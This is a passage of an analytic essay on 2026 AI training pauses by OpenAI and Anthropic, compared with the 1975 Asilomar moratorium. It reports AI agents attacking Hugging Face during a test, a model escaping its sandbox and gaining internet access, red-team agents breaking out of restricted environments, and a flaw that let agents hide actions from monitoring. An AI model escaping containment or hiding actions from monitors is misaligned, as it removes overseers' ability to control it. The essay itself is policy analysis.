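Six months later the companies did pause some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its training. It had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

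OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave two reasons for the pause. The company's AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test, and early evidence suggested that its coming model Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, likewise traced the pause to a model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI could also have been responding to the appeal in *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff statement published three weeks before the announcement. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer had both signed the statement, and the announcement's title also used the word "pacing". The statement may have made a pause easier to announce, but OpenAI would probably have paused without it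 and is much less likely to have paused without the July attack.

The next pause had an even plainer cause. In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models while it strengthened its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of testing those defences with teams of AI agents, which tried to break out of its restricted environments. Some succeeded by finding unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The company fixed these, then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October.

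OpenAI disclosed this publicly about three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. So the company whose safeguards had failed decided by itself when they were good enough, whereas the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 decided together by a show of hands. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

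The table compares the two letters and each later case by what each one covered, who signed or decided, whether they controlled the work, and whether laboratories held back.

| Case | Work it covered | Who signed or decided | Control over the work | Did laboratories hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Any development of superintelligence | More than 50,000 people | None known at a leading laboratory | Apparently not |
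| Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge, February 2026 | None. It loosened a promise to stop | Anthropic | Full | No. A pause became less likely |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None yet. It asked the US government to help develop tools for a slowdown | 1,171 employees of AI companies | Amodei had it at Anthropic, a few research chiefs had some, and most had none | It did not ask them to |
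| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Some of its own reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Full | Yes, for about two weeks, after its own incident |
| Anthropic's pause, August 2026 | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Anthropic | Full | Yes, for several weeks, after disclosing incidents in its own tests |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Improvement of the most capable models, which it wanted to slow | Amodei | Full at Anthropic, none elsewhere | Anthropic delayed a run by at least six weeks. No rival is known to have done so in response |
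| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | OpenAI | Full | Yes, for 11 days, after its own incident |

### What the later cases do to the explanations

Work stopped only where the person or company deciding could stop it directly. That supports the idea that direct control is necessary, but it was not enough. Anthropic had full control in February 2026 but loosened its promise because of what competitors might do. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included people who could have slowed their own companies, but they turned to the government because they thought no company would slow down alone.

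No academy or public funder backed any of the pauses, and nobody promised a meeting that would end them. If Anthropic's six-week delay counts as an answer to an appeal, then backing and a promised meeting are not necessary, and only seven of the 31 combinations remain, those drawn only from control, narrowness and low cost. Amodei had asked for a general slowdown, so narrowness would not be necessary either, which would leave control, low cost, or both. Anthropic's decision in February then counts against control alone as the explanation. But a company following its own chief executive's advice is an odd example of a laboratory answering an appeal, so the case for eliminating these combinations is weaker than the count suggests.

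The burden of waiting is a better explanation for the different outcomes. OpenAI's September pause covered a lot of work but lasted only 11 days, about 6% of the six-month minimum proposed in the 2023 letter. Anthropic's pause lasted six weeks, less than a quarter of that minimum. The companies have shown that they can manage short pauses, but nobody has yet tested whether one of them would accept six months.

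Comparing Anthropic's own rule with the law Amodei proposed also gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. The law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, while Anthropic, according to La Nación, adopted an experimental wait of 14 days for itself. The gap probably exists largely because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, whereas a law would hold them all back equally. The institute relied on the same reasoning in 2023.

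There has been some movement towards a shared commitment. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that by early December 2026 OpenAI had agreed to admit at least some outside evaluators into the company, a step Amodei had urged. It had also published its models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) over time and suggested using it to track the pace of progress. This would give companies a number to compare, which the 2023 letter did not provide, but it would not oblige any of them to stop.

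The later cases also suggest a seventh explanation, which cannot be tested with either letter. In those cases, companies stopped after their own systems had done something alarming. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* announced a voluntary halt without any such incident, so an incident is evidently not always necessary, though it may be where stopping is expensive.

### Whether 1974 is a fair precedent

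Some people saw the resemblance at once. In *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities*, a segment of the radio programme Science Friday broadcast soon after the 2023 letter came out, the host described déjà vu about the meeting that Berg and Singer had helped to organise. Quartz presented biotechnology's record since 1975 as a model for AI. It quoted Berg's judgment that the resulting rules had "proved remarkably effective", and noted that the 2017 AI principles lacked a comparable industry-wide agreement on which kinds of research are hazardous. Tegmark told Albergotti that, to begin, AI regulators could "just copy what biologists have done".

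Michael Rogers, who covered the Asilomar conference as a reporter, accepts that the two letters are alike. He adds that in both cases a fairly specific worry led the public to talk about much larger ones, a similarity the others miss. The biologists' fear of accidental infection grew into fears of engineered plagues and designer children, and the letter about training runs soon had people discussing unemployment and military AI. But he doubts that the same remedy will work for AI, because universities are easier to regulate than private companies and he expects politicians to write the rules for AI, whereas scientists drafted their own in 1975.

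Rogers also finds reassurance in genetics. Genomes turned out to be far more complicated than expected, which gave people decades to adjust. He thinks AI may allow similar time because a system would need consciousness before it could threaten humanity. This is the weakest part of his argument, because AI systems can do harm whether or not they are conscious, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked another company in 2026.

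The Harvard International Review uses Asilomar as a precedent but distrusts the scientists behind it, arguing that they restrained themselves partly to keep Congress from restraining them. It concludes that AI needs strong public oversight and "speed bumps", but not necessarily a complete pause. Fear of legislation helps explain why a divided meeting agreed on rules in February 1975. It is a weaker explanation for the deferral, which began in July 1974, before the public had taken much notice. The threat of legislation also seems to have had little effect on AI companies; in May 2023 Altman asked senators for a licensing agency.

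Blue and Hogan reject both the comparison and the original. They argue that publicly funded scientists ran the 1975 conference, while wealthy people with a financial interest in AI ran the institute's version. They also argue that the biologists dealt with laboratory hazards they understood, while the institute speculated about extinction and neglected the harms AI was already doing. They give a moratorium on AI a "slim to none" chance because it conflicts with the industry's search for profit. The companies had already ignored the request by the time they published. Their contrast between known and speculative dangers is too sharp, since the dangers of 1974 were also conjectural, but their point about financial interest is much stronger.

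Their deeper objection is that both processes let experts decide what the public should worry about. Following the scholar Ben Hurlbut, they hold that society should shape a technology through a shared idea of the public good, and that the people who stand to profit should not decide alone. They also report that participants at a meeting in 2000, many of whom had organised the original conference, concluded that its model no longer suited even biology, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and too many scientists had commercial ties. If that is right, the AI letter met obstacles in 2023 that had already appeared in genetics more than twenty years earlier.

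An exclusive process may even have helped the moratorium work, if Cobb was right in the fiftieth-anniversary podcast *Science, Interrupted* that the signers' strength was that they knew the whole field. A wider group that included critics such as Beckwith might never have agreed on two short definitions that a laboratory could follow. Yi's account of the later commercial races, also from 2025, suggests that the biologists managed a seven-month pause because they asked for it early, before their method was worth much money.
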